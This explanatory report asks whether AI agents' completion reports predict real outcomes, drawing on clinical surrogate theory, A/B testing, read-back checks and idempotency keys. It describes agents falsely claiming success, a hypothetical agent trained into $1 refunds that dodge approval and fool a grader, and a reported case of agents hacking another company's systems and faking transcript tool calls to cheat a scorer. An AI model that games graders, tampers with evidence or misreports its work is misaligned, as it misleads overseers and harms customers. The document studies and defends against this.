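A completion signal can help a company decide whether one run succeeded or whether an upgrade improved the agent. Judging a run requires individual-level validity, which means that the signal predicts that run's real outcome. Judging an upgrade requires trial-level validity, which means that the upgrade's effect on the signal predicts its effect on real outcomes. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* gives an example from breast cancer, where drug treatment before surgery sometimes removes all detectable cancer from the tissue. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those whose cancer disappeared later relapsed or died at 0.44 times the rate of the others. But a treatment's effect on how often the cancer disappeared hardly predicted its effect on relapses and deaths (R² = 0.03).

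Success reports can have the same weakness. Suppose two models each complete 800 of 1,000 tasks and report every success. The first also claims success on 13% of its failures and the second on 79%, the lowest and highest rates that Advani found in customer service. The first model therefore reports 826 successes and the second 958. A success report is fairly good evidence about a single run, since 97% of the first model's reports are true and 84% of the second's. But switching from the first model to the second would raise the reported success rate by 13 points, even though both complete the same number of tasks.

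A signal can also be weak evidence about a single run when it comes from a program instead of the agent. When Yan and colleagues had agents write tests to expose software bugs, 722 of the 1,255 runs produced a test that failed on the faulty code, as a good test should. Only 208 of those tests (28.8%) also passed after the researchers applied the real fix, gave the same result when repeated, and still failed after an unrelated change to the code. Most of the others had failed for reasons unrelated to the bug.

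### An upgrade that delivers fewer emails

In an invented example, a company gives two versions of an agent 1,000 emails each to send. An email arrives only if the agent has reported it as sent.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as sent | 900 | 980 |
| Arrived | 880 | 850 |
| Reported as sent but never arrived | 20 | 130 |
| Reported as not sent | 100 | 20 |

The signal rises by 8 percentage points and the effect falls by 3. This could happen if the new version reports "sent" as soon as the email service accepts a message, and also uses a sender address that some mail servers reject.

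Three of Prentice's four conditions hold. The upgrade changes the signal, it changes the number of emails that arrive, and an email reported as sent is much more likely to arrive than one that isn't. The independence condition fails, because it requires emails with the same signal to have the same chance of arriving under both versions:

P(arrived | "sent", old version) = 880/900 = 97.8%

P(arrived | "sent", new version) = 850/980 = 86.7%

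A manager who applied the old rate to the new version would expect about 958 emails to arrive, 78 more than before. Instead, 30 fewer arrive than before. As in the surrogate paradox, the upgrade makes results worse even though it improves a signal that is associated with better results under both versions.

The company would notice the failed condition sooner than the fall in arrivals. With 1,000 emails per version, a fall of 3 points is only just distinguishable from chance, but checking 100 "sent" emails from each version would reveal about 2 missing from the old version and 13 from the new one. The company would still have to count arrivals, because the condition can fail even when just as many emails arrive. If the new version had delivered the same 880 emails as the old one but also reported 100 undeliverable ones as sent, the share of "sent" emails that arrived would have fallen to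 89.8%.

The 3-point fall understates the damage if staff resend the emails that the agent reports it couldn't send. If 90% of those then arrive, the old version ends up with 970 delivered emails and the new one with 868. Doctors in cancer trials similarly affect the final outcome when they change a patient's treatment because of the surrogate.

### Can a test score replace an experiment on users?

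Companies often score a new version of a product on test tasks, then run an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old or new version and compares the outcomes. Schultzberg examines when the score is good enough to skip the A/B test. In the main example, the score rates a support agent's replies, and the outcome is whether the customer's problem stays solved for a week without human help. This research is about product evaluation and doesn't measure completion claims, but the same reasoning applies to any signal a company uses to compare versions.

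Schultzberg proves that individual-level and trial-level validity are independent by constructing a case of each without the other. In the first, T is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old one, S is the score and Y is the outcome:

S = δT + noise

Y = (c/δ)S + noise

Suppose each upgrade raises the score by δ, which is 1 or 2, and each point of score changes the outcome by c/δ, where c is +1 or −1. Both δ and c are chosen at random. The version affects the outcome only through the score, so all four of Prentice's conditions hold in every comparison. But the upgrade changes the outcome by (c/δ) × δ = c, and δ gives no information about c. If a company saw the score rise by 2 points, the upgrade would still have a 50% chance of making the outcome worse.

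The second case reverses the result:

S = δT + noise

Y = δT + separate noise

The upgrade now has the same effect, δ, on the score and the outcome, so its effect on the score perfectly predicts its effect on the outcome. But the independence condition fails because the score is a noisy measure of the improvement, and among runs with the same score, the outcome still depends on the version. Real products are unlikely to match either case exactly, but a company can't assume that a signal that is accurate within each version will also identify the better version.

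A company needs data from many past upgrades to learn how well score changes predict outcome changes. Both measurements contain random error, which can make a true R² of 0.6 look like 0.24, as in the earlier example. Schultzberg corrects for this by subtracting the known sampling error from the observed variation. In simulations with 200 past upgrades, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as real variation, the uncorrected estimate averaged 0.13 and the corrected one 0.53. Individual corrected estimates were still typically off by about 0.17.

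Even a fairly good score settles few decisions. In an illustration with an R² of 0.6, an upgrade that raises the score by x percentage points has a predicted effect on the outcome of about

0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5)

percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.22. A gain of 2.94 points therefore predicts an effect of 0.28, which leaves a 10% chance that the true effect is zero or negative. A company that accepts this risk could release upgrades above 2.94 points without an A/B test and drop those below −3.02. Only 14% of upgrades would pass the upper threshold and 6% would fall below the lower one, so the other 80% would still need an A/B test.

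A larger set of test tasks reduces random error, but it doesn't correct a judge that treats two versions differently. Suppose an upgrade raises the true share of good replies from 63% to 65%. An LLM judge recognises 90% of the old version's good replies but only 87% of the new version's, perhaps because their style is unfamiliar, and it accepts 5% of bad replies from either version. The scores are then

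old version: 0.90 × 63% + 0.05 × 37% = 58.55%

new version: 0.87 × 65% + 0.05 × 35% = 58.30%

Quality has risen by 2 points, but the score has fallen by 0.25. With completion reports, the error could easily go the other way and make an upgrade look better than it was. In the study of 35 versions of a coding agent, judges accepted more of the failed changes as the agent became more capable. A company can find the direction of the error by having people label a sample of runs from both versions and measuring the judge's accuracy on each version.

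### Evidence from real products

Schultzberg also applied the method to 183 headline tests from the media site Upworthy. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline stated what readers would get. After correction for noise, the R² between these ratings and the share of readers who clicked was 0.023. To be reasonably sure of more clicks, a new headline would have needed to gain 134 points on a 100-point scale, so the rule required an A/B test for all 183 changes. Both measurements were fairly precise, so noise doesn't explain the weak relationship. But GPT-4o-mini rated clarity, and a vague headline can attract more clicks. The result is therefore weak evidence against scores that measure something closer to their outcome.

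Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging result from the bank Nubank in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*. They released ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries. Versions that failed fewer checks before release generally received better customer ratings. The two best versions reduced failures by 20 to 25 percentage points and raised the customer rating by 37 points. A version that failed almost as many checks as before left the rating almost unchanged.

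This is useful evidence, but weaker than ten separate trials would be. Later versions built on earlier ones. The bank had also used the checks to exclude unpromising versions, so nobody knows how customers would have rated those. Gupta and colleagues also don't give a correlation coefficient. The customer rating is itself a surrogate, since the survey comes immediately after the conversation. A customer who has just been falsely promised a replacement card might rate the agent highly.

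A company also has to decide which past upgrades are comparable. Schultzberg describes two kinds of change and a score that does not predict the outcome within either kind. If one kind raises both the score and the outcome by 3 points on average and the other lowers both by 3, combining them can produce an R² of 0.81. A company might get such a figure by mixing model replacements with small prompt edits, but that figure would not help it choose between two edits.

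Cancer researchers have seen the link between a proxy and survival weaken in new trials. In 10 trials of colorectal cancer treatments, the effect on tumour growth predicted the effect on survival almost perfectly (R² = 0.98), according to *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*. In a more recent analysis of 22 trials, R² was 0.46. One possible reason is that doctors by then had more effective drugs to give patients after their tumours grew. A company that validated an agent's completion signal with one model should likewise expect to validate it again after switching to another.

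### Four causes of misleading signals

Each of the causal routes to failure that Fleming and DeMets described has a counterpart in agents.

| Cause | Agent case |
|---|---|
| The signal is not on the causal path to the effect | Two agent designs in AppWorld wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the result (Advani) |
| The signal covers only one of several necessary steps | An expected change was missing in 25% of failed business tasks (Li and colleagues) |
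| The effect bypasses the signal | A payment company issues a refund, but its reply gets lost and the agent sees a failure |
| The action has other effects | The agent made a change nobody had asked for in 43% of failed business tasks (Li and colleagues) |

For the AppWorld designs, an upgrade that made agents finish more often would have produced more "success" entries even if the agents completed no more tasks. The business tasks often involve many steps. Those set in a hotel-booking service average 8.8 actions, so a successful reply to one call leaves most of the task unconfirmed.

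If an action takes effect but the completion signal doesn't record it, a company could reject a good upgrade. For example, a new tool that waits less time for replies would report more failures, even if just as many refunds went through. The agent might also repeat refunds that had gone through but were reported as failures. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend designing any tool that takes an action so that repeating a call has no additional effect.

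The percentages in the table come from failed runs, so they don't show how often missing or unwanted changes would mislead a company comparing two versions.

### What makes agents easier to test

A patient's survival can take years to observe, but a program can often check an agent's digital effects within seconds by looking up a booking or opening a file. Li and colleagues checked the final database after every run. A company that can do the same can compare two versions of an agent directly by their effects, without first validating the agent's reports.

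Some effects are still slow, such as a refund that takes ten business days to reach a bank account. The payment company's database record of the refund is also a surrogate for what the customer wanted. But it is a much closer one than the agent's message, because less can go wrong after the company records the refund than after the agent first requests it.

Microsoft's test software restores the original records before each attempt, so a company can run the old and new versions on the same task. No clinical trial can do this, because even when a trial gives each patient both treatments in turn, researchers can't return the patient to exactly the same state before the second one. The company can then find the tasks that only the new version reports as done and check whether those reports are true. In the email example, this would separate emails that the upgrade actually got delivered from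 undeliverable ones that it only relabelled.

The company would need to run each version several times, because a model's results vary between runs. But extra runs cost little money, and a failed run in a simulation harms nobody.

Comparable upgrades are much scarcer than runs. A million runs of two versions still provide only one pair of effects, one on the proxy and one on the real outcome, just as a large trial of two drugs does. Schultzberg simulated rules meant to ensure that at most 5% of the upgrades released without an A/B test had no benefit or did harm. Rules based on 100 past upgrades exceeded that limit 20% of the time, and rules based on 400 exceeded it 6% of the time. Few companies have hundreds of comparable upgrades, so checking each new version's effect on real outcomes is usually more practical than proving that its reports can replace that check.

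### What makes agents harder to test

An upgrade to an agent can change both its work and its reports of that work, whereas a blood pressure drug changes the patient's pressure but not how it is measured. Prompting an agent to sound more reassuring, for example, could raise the number of success reports without affecting the work. Training can also favour false reports if it rewards convincing messages, and nothing comparable pushes blood pressure readings away from the truth.

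The agent may also write the evidence that a company uses to check its reports. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) shows how misleading such a check can be. It studies a score that compares the first 50 characters of two models' replies to detect when only one of them refuses a request. The score's AUROC was 0.985 against refusal keywords in the same 50 characters, but only 0.592 against a judge's reading of the full replies. When a user asked about stealing a car, one model opened with a refusal and the other with its usual introduction about a thinking process. The score counted this as a disagreement, although the second model also went on to refuse.

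Weon and Kang caution that this result depends on how the judge labels refusals. They found a similar problem in a more controlled test of a score meant to track whether answers were correct. When the score and a simple text-matching label both used only the first 50 characters, the score's AUROC was 0.184 higher against that label than against actual correctness. With 120 characters or more, the difference was at most 0.045. A company would risk the same mistake if it tested an agent's "done" messages against a log the agent had written.

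Errors shared by a signal and the outcome can also make the signal look better than it is at predicting the effects of upgrades. When Schultzberg simulated a correlation of 0.5 between errors in the score and errors in the outcome, the estimated R² averaged 0.98, although the true value was 0.60. This could happen if a company took both measures from the same user sessions. In medicine, deaths are recorded separately from the scans that measure tumours. Yan and colleagues created a similar separation by hiding the real bug fix from both the agent and the judge, so neither could tailor its work to the final check.

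## How can a completion signal be tied to the effect?

A company that can check the system where the effect should appear doesn't have to rely on an agent's account of its work. Computer scientists worked out why such a check is necessary long before AI agents existed, while studying how a program could know that a file had arrived intact.

### The end-to-end argument

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes a program that copies a file from computer A to computer B. Computer A reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets, a network carries the packets, and computer B reassembles them and writes the file to its own disk. A disk can return wrong data, a program can miscopy it, the network can lose a packet, and either computer can crash partway through.

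Saltzer and his co-authors recommend checking the file at the end of the transfer instead of trying to make each step reliable. Computer B reads the finished file back from its disk, calculates a checksum (a short number that depends on the whole contents) and sends it to computer A. The program declares the transfer complete only if this checksum matches that of the original. Otherwise it can start again. A perfect network would make retries rarer, but the program would still need the check because the disks and software at either end can fail.

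Programmers at MIT once assumed that their network delivered data reliably because it verified a checksum on every hop between gateways, the computers that linked its parts. But the data was unprotected inside each gateway, and one gateway began to swap two bytes about once in every million bytes. This corrupted some of an operating system's source files, and their owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

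The same reasoning applies to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, confirmed every message it delivered, but this was of little use to applications, which needed to know whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Saltzer and colleagues point out that only the target application can reply "I did it" or "I didn't." For the $80 refund, the payment company can confirm whether it made the refund, but only the customer's bank can confirm whether the money arrived.

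Intermediate checks still save time. If a network loses 1% of packets, a file of 500 packets arrives complete in fewer than 1% of attempts, so a program that checked only at the end would need about 150 tries. An agent's tools should likewise report errors as early as possible, but a company shouldn't count an early reply as completion.

### Fixing the postcondition before the run

The postcondition given earlier for the lamp, a successful $80 refund for the order, would also be true if the agent had refunded the customer twice. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, use a stricter format to test agents on copies of services such as Slack and Google Calendar. They save all the records before and after a run and compute what the agent added,

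Δ_added = T_after \ T_before,

and likewise what it deleted or changed. Each condition then names a type of change, a table of records, the required values and the number of records that should match. In this format, the lamp's postcondition might be:

| Change | Table | Required values | Expected number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added | Refunds | This order, $80, `succeeded` | 1 |
| Added | Refunds | Any | 1 |
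| Changed | Orders | Any order except this one | 0 |
| Deleted | Orders | Any | 0 |

The second row catches a duplicate refund or one for the wrong customer. Pysklo and colleagues can count every new record because each run has its own copy of the service. In a live system, staff issue refunds at the same time, so the shop would have to count only changes made through the agent's account.

Postconditions should be written before the agent starts, and they should be based on the customer's request rather than on the agent's tool calls. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1,350 runs in which agents filled in grids such as a weekly plan. The agents declared 1,074 of them finished, but in 393 of these the grid contained a wrong value that a tool reply had confirmed as set. The tool had done what the agent asked,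 so a postcondition copied from the agent's tool call would have passed.

### Reading the target system

A postcondition ties a completion signal to the effect only if it checks the target system. An example postcondition in *ToolGate* (2026) checks only whether a weather tool's reply contains a temperature, a description of the weather and a humidity value. That catches a malformed reply, but a refund tool could return a well-formed reply with a number, an amount and the word "success" without issuing a refund.

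A read-back is a separate, read-only query of the target system after the action. For the lamp, the harness could request all refunds on the order from the payment company. Searching by order would also reveal a second refund, which a search by the refund number the tool returned would miss. The query should use different code from the refund tool, because a tool that never contacted the payment company might also answer the query from a record it invented.

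*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) presents a general check of this kind for agents that use desktop software. When the agent declares a task finished, a second model receives only the original instruction and the ability to inspect the computer, not the agent's messages or its reasons for stopping. The second model must then find the file or database the task names. In one task, an agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A copy in the Downloads folder was complete, but the second model found only 8 events in the calendar itself and sent the agent back to work.

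The checker was much worse at recognising wrong values. Of the 76 imperfect results it checked, it rejected 8 and passed 68. A check for missing files, unsaved changes and similar faults could have caught only 14 of those 68. In most of the others, the agent had misread the instruction or calculated something wrongly, and the checker had no list of correct values to compare with the result. It had to work them out from the same sources as the agent, so it could make the same mistake. Even a check that doesn't rely on the agent's account therefore needs expected values that someone else has set.

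### True, false or unknown

If a read-back finds no refund, the refund may still be on its way. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues therefore let a check return true, false or unknown. The harder decision is when a check that still finds no refund should return false instead of unknown.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, gives the condition. Suppose a request times out at t₀, the service never takes longer than Δ after that to carry out a request, and a completed change takes at most λ to show up in a lookup. An empty lookup proves that the request failed only after

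t₀ + Δ + λ.

If the payment company guarantees a Δ of 60 seconds and a λ of 30, an empty lookup after 40 seconds means "unknown" and one after 90 seconds means "false". Few services publish such a limit.

Li proves that without a limit, no amount of checking can guarantee that an action happens exactly once. If the refund request times out and a lookup finds nothing, the request may have been lost, in which case the agent has to send it again, or it may be waiting in a queue and go through in ten minutes. The agent can't tell these cases apart, so any rule that makes it resend a lost request within those ten minutes also makes it resend a queued one, and the customer then receives $160.

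This happened often in Li's experiment, which covered 25,930 runs by nine models on simulated services. When an action had worked and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models almost always checked first and repeated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still in progress, they checked, found nothing and created a duplicate in 56% of runs. Across all nine models, 123 agents waited at least a minute before retrying, and all of them caused duplicates. Nearly all had waited out the documented delay λ, but they counted it from the error, when it starts only once the service has carried out the request.

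An outdated lookup can be worse than none. When the strongest models had such a lookup for an action that wasn't safe to repeat, they duplicated the action in about 30% of the runs where it had taken effect or was about to. When they had no way to check, the rate was 13%, because they usually asked a simulated human operator. That operator always knew the truth, which real staff might not, but the agents with a lookup still erred by treating "not visible" as "not done".

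Allowing an "unknown" answer means some tasks go uncompleted, but it also prevents some wrong outcomes. In Li's tests of real tools where the first reply never arrived, always waiting completed no tasks, and retrying immediately left some in the wrong state. A third rule allowed a retry only when a late first attempt could be shown to do no harm. Under that rule, six of the nine tasks were completed correctly and the other three were reported as ambiguous.

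### Making a request safe to repeat

An idempotency key is an identifier that the sender attaches to a request and reuses in every retry. The service carries out the request at most once per key and answers repeats with the original result, so the sender can retry without knowing whether the first request worked. If the delayed refund request arrives after a retry with the same key, the service doesn't issue a second refund. Saltzer and colleagues explained that the network can't provide this protection because it treats an application's retry as a new message.

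When Li had every action accept a key, the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%, although nobody told the agents to use the keys. The table compares keys with waiting in runs where a request finished late. A run counts as a success if the agent completed the task and no action took effect more times than it should have.

| Approach | Success when requests finish after 90 seconds | Success when they take 40 seconds to 2 hours | Average simulated time in the second case |
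|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute, then check | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | – | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys available for every action | 91% | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Waiting works better than keys if the delay is short and known, but if the delay varies widely, even an hour isn't always enough. The keys fell short of 100% because the agents sometimes misused them. None of the 432 retries with the original key caused a duplicate. But 68% of the 56 retries where the first request had no key caused one, as did both retries where the agent invented a new key, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one.

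The harness should therefore create the key. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues compute it from the request:

k = hash(agent_id, action_type, payload, timestamp_bucket)

The last part is the time, rounded to an interval. A retry that falls into the next interval gets a new key and can pay the customer again. If the customer returns two identical lamps within one interval, the two legitimate refunds could get the same key, so the service would ignore the second. It is safer to assign a key when the shop registers the return and keep it until the refund is settled.

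Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, points out that an interface can help an agent either by showing which of two situations it is in or by making the same action safe in both. A read-back does the first. A key does the second, so it can stop the shop from paying twice but can't show that the customer was paid.

### Verify before retry

In August 2026, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues combined keys and read-backs in a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It works as follows:

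1. Send the request with a key.
2. If the reply clearly reports success, return success.
3. If it clearly reports failure, return failure.
4. If the reply is unclear, for example a timeout, wait and check the postcondition. If it is true, return success. If it is false, send the request again with the same key. If the answer is unknown, go round again.
5. When the allowed number of rounds runs out, return failure.

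They compared this program with the agent described earlier, which repeated failed calls without checking. They used each method in 150 of the 300 runs, with the same sequence of simulated faults for both.

| Task, at the highest fault level | Success without checks | Success with checks | Duplicates without checks | Duplicates with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate a customer and send one welcome message | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
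| Record an invoice | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

The gains on the customer task and the drop in duplicates on both tasks are too large to be plausibly due to chance, except that success on the customer task rose only from 92% to 100% at the lowest fault level, which could be chance. At the highest fault level, a fifth of the runs still had duplicates, so some repeated requests must have had different keys or reached a tool that ignored the keys.

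A smaller experiment on the customer task separated checking from retrying. The agent that retried blindly succeeded in about 58% of runs. One that checked after an unclear reply but never retried succeeded in about 80%, and the full method succeeded in about 72%. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, but retrying clearly added little. Most of the benefit came from finding that the action had already worked.

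The comparison also favored the program, because the researchers had instructed the other agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Newer models often check unprompted. Of the runs with faults, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 77% without duplicates both before and after Li added a similar program. A weaker model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, improved from 59% to 62%.

Step 2 is the main weakness when it comes to false reports of completion. The program accepts a plain "success" without checking the target system, so it doesn't catch a tool that reports a refund it never made. Step 5 makes the opposite mistake by turning "unknown" into "failure". An employee who reads that the refund failed may issue another one by hand.

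Step 2 would miss one case in Li's runs, in which the simulated network delivered a request twice and the agent received an ordinary success reply. With no error to prompt a check, the strongest models ended up with duplicates in 74% of these runs. Only a key on the first request could have prevented the duplicate, but a read-back that counted refunds would have found it. In 90% of all runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed.

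The fix is to check the postcondition after every reply, even one that clearly reports success, and to return "unknown" when the check can't decide. Wang tested these checks on three model families, with faults that included false reports that an operation had finished. Wrong final claims fell by 27.8 percentage points on average. The benefit varied a lot between models, probably because some already checked more on their own.

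### Who writes the status?

A wrong status in the record misleads the agent as well as the user. Pakhomov and colleagues paused agents in AppWorld, the test built on simulated personal apps, just after a change to a database. They separately varied whether the change was really in the database and whether the tool's reply reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over.

| | Reply reports success | Reply reports failure |
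|---|---|---|
| The change is missing | 28% of tasks completed | 45% |
| The change is there | 49% | 38% |

The models did better in both rows when the reply was true. After a false report of failure, Claude Sonnet 5 often repeated the action. When the action was adding a record, it added the record again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after a true report of success. The two replies differed in wording, and only the failure message mentioned whether any data had changed, so whether the reply was true may not explain the whole difference.

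A harness that condenses a long conversation can create the same problem. In the grid-filling test, the researchers replaced an agent's mistaken step in the record with a correct one but left the wrong value in the grid. The next model then filled in 44% of the remaining values correctly, compared with 50% when the record kept the original mistake. With a note that described the mistake and gave the right value, it reached 66%. The note helped partly because it gave the right value, but the corrected record also contained that value and still lowered accuracy.

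These results support keeping the status outside the model's control. The system that carries out the action should supply the status, the harness should store it, and any summary of the conversation should copy it unchanged. The model can still explain the result to the customer, but it shouldn't be able to set the status field that the shop's other programs read.

The status also needs more than one word for success. Four would be enough for the refund:

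| Status | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Requested | The harness has a record of sending the request |
| Accepted | The payment company has replied with a refund number |
| Applied | The payment company reports that it has carried out the refund |
| Observed | A separate lookup has found that the postcondition is true |

The remaining statuses are "failed" and "unknown". An "observed" status should always include where and when the effect was observed, because a lookup might find the refund in the payment company's records on Monday, a week before the money reaches the customer's account. A status can also be reversed, for example when a bank returns the money, so a scheduled program has to check again after the agent has finished.

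### Reporting what a program is waiting for

A harness can sometimes prevent false reports without any postcondition. For example, a command-line program may get no answer to its question, skip the action and still return 0. Yang and colleagues built a tool called RECEIPT that keeps the program's input open, so the program waits instead of treating the lack of a reply as an answer. RECEIPT checks with the operating system ten times a second to see what each part of the program is waiting for. If the program has been waiting for input for a full second, with no output and almost no computation, RECEIPT stops it. The agent then receives the program's name, its question and a warning that any earlier effects are unverified.

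The researchers tested RECEIPT with the same five models and tasks as in their comparison of closed input and a terminal, again with 225 runs per condition.

| Condition | Tasks completed | False claims of success | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input closed | 153 | 34 | 4.4 million |
| Terminal where nobody types | 158 | 28 | 10.4 million |
| RECEIPT without its report | 162 | 20 | 7.8 million |
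| RECEIPT | 176 | 9 | 7.9 million |

RECEIPT reduced the number of failures and cut the share that the models misreported from 47% to 18%. The third condition stopped programs that were waiting in the same way, but told the agent only that the command had been interrupted. It led to more than twice as many false claims as the full report, so telling the agent what had happened accounted for much of the benefit. The difference remained when the researchers repeated both conditions with identical connections for input and output (20 false claims against 8).

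Asking for more care had little effect. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B made six false claims in 45 runs with closed input. Instructing it to verify the goal before finishing reduced that to five. A program that compared each result with patterns from thousands of successful coding runs left the number at six, perhaps because a general pattern can't express what a particular task requires.

RECEIPT detects only one cause of false success, a command waiting at a terminal. It reported 102 of 120 such commands and interrupted none of the 119 commands that were doing something else. It would miss a program that skips its action without asking a question.

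### Costs and blind spots

Every check takes time, and some take a lot. With StateAct's independent checker, agents fully completed 27% of tasks, compared with 23% without it. The checker sent agents back to work on 28 tasks, and only 6 of those ended in full success. Someone also has to write a postcondition for each type of task, so a shop might reasonably write one for refunds and check only a sample of its routine emails.

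The agent shouldn't make that choice. Li found no sign that agents were more careful with actions they couldn't undo. After an unclear reply, they repeated irreversible actions without checking in 9.6% of runs and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

A promise to check can make an agent less careful. Li gave GPT-6 Sol a safety program that announced it would verify any repeated action. When requests were still in progress, the model asked a human for help in 12% of runs without the program but only 3% with it. Duplicates rose from 50% to 71% because the program's lookup couldn't detect unfinished requests either. Li suggests attaching keys silently, or telling the agent that the outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it.

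A postcondition can also be true when the task has failed, because its author left something out. If the customer wanted a replacement lamp, a correct $80 refund still passes every check in the table above. Only the customer can correct that mistake, so the shop should confirm the request with them before the agent starts.

Some effects leave no record. Suppose an insurer has an agent write to customers about a change in their cover. The insurer can confirm that the letter has the right text and that the postal service delivered it, but it has no record of whether the customer understood it. To find out, it could phone a sample of customers and ask what has changed. For everyone else, its records support a status of "delivered" at most.

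## Does a good signal stay good once people and models rely on it?

An insurer that phones a sample of customers learns how often they understood letters marked "delivered", but only for the period when it made the calls. That figure can go out of date, because training or selecting an agent on a signal favours whatever raises the signal, even if it doesn't produce the intended outcome. A company that trusts a signal also tends to stop checking outcomes, so it no longer collects the data that would show a decline.

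### Training on the signal

Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Suppose the shop requires a colleague's approval for refunds above $50. It trains its support agent on $80 refunds, but the grader checks only that a refund record exists for the order.

Before training, the agent asks for approval in every run. It receives approval in 900 of 1,000 runs and creates a refund in each of those 900, with the right amount in 891. When there is a record, the refund is therefore correct 99% of the time, so the shop has good reason to trust the record.

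In the other 100 runs, the agent usually reports that it couldn't make the refund, and the grader gives it 0. Occasionally it requests a refund of $1 instead, which needs no approval. The record now exists, so the grader gives it 1, and training makes this behaviour more common. Eventually the agent does this whenever approval is slow, and only 10 runs end without a record because the agent ran out of steps while waiting. An agent that never asks for approval avoids those 10 failures too, so further training favours not asking.

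| | Before training | After some training | After more training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with a refund record | 900 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Runs with a correct refund | 891 | 891 | 0 |
| Share of records that are correct | 99% | 90% | 0% |

In the middle column, the agent makes as many correct refunds as before, but 90 customers who would have heard that their refund failed now get $1 and a confirmation.

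A company can cause the same decline without training a model. If it tries several prompts and keeps the one that produces the most records, it will favor a prompt that leads to $1 refunds, although it can only pick up shortcuts that at least one of the prompts already produces. Repeated attempts also make a pass mark less reliable. Schultzberg warns that when teams adjust an upgrade until it just passes, the released upgrades cluster near the threshold, where the risk of a useless or harmful change is highest.

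Adding the amount to the check would stop the $1 refunds, and a fuller postcondition would close other gaps. But any check's accuracy before the shop trains on it is weak evidence of its accuracy afterwards. The shop needs a second check that it doesn't use for training or selection, and it has to compare the two after every round.

Agents can also tamper with the evidence. Smyth and colleagues describe an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking test. The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried out ways to alter them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. This was one unusual incident, but it shows that a record can stop being independent evidence once an agent expects someone to grade it.

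### When outcome data stop arriving

Under Schultzberg's rule, a company releases high-scoring upgrades without an A/B test and measures real outcomes only for those with middling scores. Schultzberg proves that the company can't tell from these tests whether the rule still works, because the results could be the same whether none, some or all of the upgrades released without a test are useless or harmful.

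The proposed remedy is a randomised audit, in which the company runs an A/B test on a random share of the upgrades it would otherwise have released without one. Because the choice is random, the audited upgrades represent all the released ones. The test can run while the upgrade is in use, so it doesn't delay the release, but some users have to stay on the old version for comparison.

Schultzberg simulated a company that considers 150 upgrades in each period. From the seventh period, upgrades that raised the true score by more than 2 points began to exploit the grader, and each point beyond 2 made the real outcome slightly worse.

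| | Without audits | With audits of 40% of releases |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations in which a monitor noticed the change | 1.7% | 96% |
| Useless or harmful releases after the change | 59 | 23 |

In Schultzberg's simulation, 31% of upgrades released without audits were useless or harmful, although the rule was meant to keep the risk at 10% or below. With audits, the monitor typically took 3.5 periods to detect the change. Schultzberg designed the change to be hard to see in ordinary A/B tests, so the simulation doesn't show how often such changes happen.

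Failures in individual runs can go unnoticed in the same way. Suppose the shop looks up every refund for a month, finds that the agent's reports are reliable, and then investigates only the failures the agent reports. If a fault at the payment company later stops some accepted refunds from being paid, the agent still marks those runs "done" and nobody looks them up. The shop hears about them only from customers who notice the money is missing.

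The FDA uses confirmatory trials to check drugs it approved on a surrogate measure, but many of these trials measured only another surrogate. The FDA needs evidence about each drug, whereas a shop that issues thousands of similar refunds can learn a lot by checking a small random sample.

### How many runs to check

Suppose the shop wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its "done" runs are false successes. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of finding none among n randomly chosen runs would be

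0.99ⁿ.

This first falls below 5% at n = 299, where it is 4.95%. So if the shop checks 299 runs and finds no false successes, it can rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. A shop with 30,000 refunds a month would have to check about 1% of them.

To show that the rate is below a stricter limit of 0.1%, the shop would need to check 2,995 runs and find no false successes. Finding a serious problem takes far fewer checks. If 7% of success reports were false, roughly the rate in Advani's customer-service data, 42 checks would give a 95% chance of finding at least one false report.

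An agent whose true rate of false success is 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing the 299-run test, which allows no false successes. The shop could instead plan for 473 runs and allow one false success, or 628 and allow two. It has to choose the number of runs in advance, because adding runs each time it finds a false success would make the stated confidence too high.

The calculation also assumes that the audit catches every false success. If the audit misses half of them, for example because it covers only the payment company's records, the shop needs 598 clean runs instead of 299.

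The shop should choose the runs after they have finished, so that neither the agent nor the staff can take more care with them. The result applies only to the mix of tasks in the sample and to that version of the agent and its tools. A rare kind of task could fail every time without pushing the overall rate above 1%.

### Rewarding an honest admission of failure

Audits find false reports after they happen, but developers can also try to train agents to make fewer. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. Every claim of success on such tasks is false, so they are easy to grade and false claims never earn a reward.

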